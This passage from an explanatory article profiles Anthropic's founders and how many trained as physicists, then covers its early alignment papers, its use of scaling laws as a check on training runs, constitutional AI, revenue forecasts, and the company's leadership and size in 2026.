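In his conversation with Amodei, Midha recalled a call in about 2020 in which Amodei and Brown told him they could get by with "like $500". He took this to mean $500,000, but Amodei told him they meant $500 million. When Anthropic announced itself in 2021, it had raised $124 million, about a quarter of that amount. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put this at 6.5 times the average for a first large funding round.

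### Three physicists, or four?

In 2023 Midha told Amodei that four of the first seven co-founders had backgrounds in physics. Amodei said that "several of our cofounders were physicists" but did not confirm the number.

Three of Anthropic's founders can be counted as physicists by education, or two if biophysics is excluded. VnExpress' *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026), a Vietnamese article about the founders' studies, lists physics doctorates for Kaplan and McCandlish and a doctorate in biophysics and computational neuroscience for Amodei. The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026), a profile in Princeton's student newspaper, calls Amodei a physics doctoral student.

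| Founder | Training | Work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Physics doctorate, in biophysics | Chief executive |
| Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics doctorate | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Theoretical physics doctorate | Chief architect |
| Tom Brown | Master's degree in computer science and brain and cognitive sciences | Computing resources |
| Chris Olah | No degree | Interpretability |
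| Daniela Amodei | Degree in English literature | President and chair of the board |
| Jack Clark | Formerly a journalist | Head of policy in late 2025 |

The information about Brown's degree comes from NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*, an undated profile and the weakest of these sources. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, counts three founders with doctorates, one former journalist and one university dropout. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish hold the three doctorates, so a fourth physicist would have to be a founder without one. Midha most likely misremembered or was thinking of the early team as a whole. Henighan would have been the fourth physicist on that team, but he is not one of the seven founders.

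Anthropic had seven co-founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, refers to the two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders". Some sources count eight, probably because some interviewers have also introduced Benjamin Mann as a co-founder. Mann is an engineer who worked on GPT-3, so including him would not supply the missing physicist.

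Sources also differ on the founding date. Kahn gives 2020, when the group left OpenAI, and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) gives 2021, when the company began.

### The first papers

Anthropic was small in 2021, so the author lists of its early papers are a rough guide to its technical staff. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from December 2021, has 22 authors, and at least five of them trained as physicists: Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Yuntao Bai. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from April 2022, has 31 authors, including the same five and two more people from physics, Sheer El-Showk and Stanislav Fort.

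That gives at least 5 of 22 authors and at least 7 of 31, a little under a quarter in each case. Some of the other authors may also have physics degrees. A quarter is a large share for a field in which most researchers come from computer science, but it also means physicists were probably a minority of Anthropic's technical staff from the start. Other early authors came from philosophy and neuroscience.

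The count can't show that Anthropic preferred physicists to equally able applicants from elsewhere, since that would take a list of the people it turned down. Acquaintance seems to have mattered for two of the people counted. Before he moved into AI, Bai wrote papers on particle scattering with Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had supervised Kaplan's doctorate. El-Showk worked on conformal field theory, one of Kaplan's subjects. Both came from the small community of theorists that Kaplan already knew, whereas a company looking for talented physicists in general could have found them in any branch of the subject, such as plasma physics or optics.

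According to VnExpress, two of the founders, Kaplan and Amodei, met in the mid-2000s when they shared a car to an event for Hertz fellows.

### Founders from other fields

According to Midha, Anthropic's early plan to put physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room came from a "very strong belief" that such a group could improve its output much faster than bigger teams with more money. The engineers were essential because they build the systems that keep thousands of processors working on one training run, and the physicists had just left colleagues at OpenAI who were very good at related work. Brown, whom NeuronFeed describes as the lead engineer on GPT-3, was the only founder who was clearly an infrastructure engineer.

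Daniela Amodei, Clark and Olah belonged to neither half, and the plan leaves out much of what they did. Daniela Amodei, a literature graduate, had spent more than five years at Stripe, where she rose to run its risk operations, before joining OpenAI in 2018 as an engineering manager. By her account in the Anthropic conversation, she found good people there who were "a little bit of a mess", and ended up running several technical teams, including the scaling team, where the physicists did their best-known work. After GPT-3, she asked her colleagues whether they had heard of trust and safety, the everyday work of stopping people from misusing a product, which she had done at Stripe.

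The Amodeis later divided the running of Anthropic in a similar way. Dario Amodei told the podcast Cheeky Pint that a company needs good strategy, which was his job, and good execution, which was his sister's. He also said that nearly everyone had warned him that having seven co-founders would be a disaster, and had been even more negative about his decision to give all seven equal equity. He thought it worked because some of them had known each other for a long time or had worked together before. If he is right, their shared history helped hold the company together, regardless of what each had studied.

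Olah's field was interpretability, and Anthropic had a team working on it from the beginning. Amodei told Midha that they had expected this research to stay separate from the work on making models more capable, but the two had become more closely linked. Stronger models could help explain the neurons of weaker ones, and understanding how a model worked often suggested ways to make it better or more efficient. Interpretability, one of the company's main lines of safety research, began there under Olah, a founder with no degree, and Kaplan considers it closer to biology than to physics.

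Clark dealt with governments. He said in the founders' conversation that specific tests made this easier, because safety was an abstract idea to policymakers until he could describe a test whose result would decide whether Anthropic released a model. National security experts were then more willing to help make the tests accurate.

### Trends as a check on training

The former OpenAI researchers brought to Anthropic a network of friends and a way of working. They still fitted trends to small models and compared large models against those trends. Kaplan said in the Y Combinator talk that he mostly used scaling laws this way, to find out whether training had gone wrong.

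A rough calculation shows the value of such a check. Suppose that the small models predict a loss of 2.00 for a large one, and that it finishes at 2.08, only 4 per cent higher. If the loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05), as in 2020, a run without faults could have reached 2.08 with 46 per cent of the compute. Amodei told Midha in September 2023 that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two. At that price, the fault would have wasted about $54 million, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it without the trend. The method can't detect faults smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs.

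Anthropic did not keep all of the 2020 scaling work. In the same conversation, Amodei described "the basic logic of the scaling laws" as increasing the model and the data each by the square root of the increase in compute. This is DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which differs from the one Amodei and his colleagues had published. He used it to argue that running the models would not become much more expensive. That forecast would have been harder to defend under the original rule, which made models grow faster as compute increased.

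The first of Anthropic's two early papers applied the method to alignment. It compared several ways of training models of various sizes towards good behaviour, to see which improved fastest as the models grew. Learning to rank better and worse answers often scaled better than imitating good ones. This result mattered for RLHF, which relies on such rankings.

An earlier study of the board game Hex by Andy Jones, one of the paper's authors, had also shown that results on small boards could predict results on larger ones. The OpenAI group had used the same idea for language models, but with the size of the network instead of the size of the problem.

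Anthropic also continued the work on human feedback. Kaplan showed the Y Combinator audience the interface the company used in 2022, where people talked to an early version of its model, Claude, and picked the better of two replies. Kaplan and Amodei then looked for a way to replace many of those human choices. In constitutional AI, as Amodei explained it to Midha, the developers write a set of principles. The model carries out a task, and a second copy of the model checks whether the result follows the principles. Training then pushes the model towards results that do.

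The first versions of this were quite complicated. One of the two, probably Kaplan, recalled in the founders' conversation that they had simplified the method until it was close to a multiple-choice exam, because language models were already good at those. He explained its success by saying that "simple things just work really, really well in AI". Kaplan credits physics for this taste for simplicity, though nothing in the method itself comes from physics.

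Amodei has also used straight lines on logarithmic axes to forecast the company's revenue. He told Cheeky Pint that at the start of 2023, when Anthropic had no revenue, he predicted $100 million for the first year, and that some investors said he had lost all credibility with them. Anthropic reached that figure, and then $1 billion the year after. By mid-2025 revenue was running at more than $4 billion a year, and in December Kahn reported that it was on course for nearly $10 billion by the end of the month.

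Amodei suspects a common cause. A model picks up rarer and rarer patterns as it grows, and he thinks it may also move up through a similar distribution of valuable tasks in the economy, though this second claim is only an analogy. The revenue trend rests on three or four yearly figures, far weaker evidence than the 2020 law for compute had. Amodei said the curve might slow once the business reached a certain size.

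### The physicists in 2026

Three of the four physicists are still among the most powerful people in the company. Amodei is chief executive. McCandlish, previously chief technology officer, is now chief architect and specialises in training large models. Kaplan is chief science officer, and in October 2024 Anthropic also made him its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides which safety tests and precautions a model needs before release. That job follows fairly directly from his research on scaling laws, which gave him a way to forecast how strong the next model would be.

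Determining what a model can do is harder than forecasting its loss. A founder pointed out in the Anthropic conversation that one success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but it is hard to show that a model lacks one, because an untried trick, such as giving the model a tool, might bring it out. Scaling laws offer little help in ruling out an ability.

Anthropic's seven founders, three of them physicists, are at first the only members of a company that holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's filing. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses the majority of the board. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to VnExpress, and The Week reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion.

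Physicists now make up a much smaller part of Anthropic's workforce, and most of the company is no longer a research group. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put its staff at about 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Kahn describes the company hiring large numbers of salespeople, marketing staff and customer support engineers while still adding researchers. Even in 2023, Amodei found it a constant struggle to keep standards up while growing. He held that "talent density beats talent mass", but said this applied less well to the commercial side, where every customer needs somebody to look after them.

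The reasons for hiring physicists have also widened. Amodei valued them as talented people who could learn a new field quickly, but in 2025 OpenAI recruited Alex Lupsasca, a black hole theorist, for his knowledge of physics. He joined a team that applies the company's models to science.

Kaplan expects AI to do much of that science itself. In the Y Combinator talk, he cited mathematics and theoretical physics as fields where people can make progress just by thinking, and imagined many AI systems together doing 50 years' worth of theoretical physics in days or weeks.
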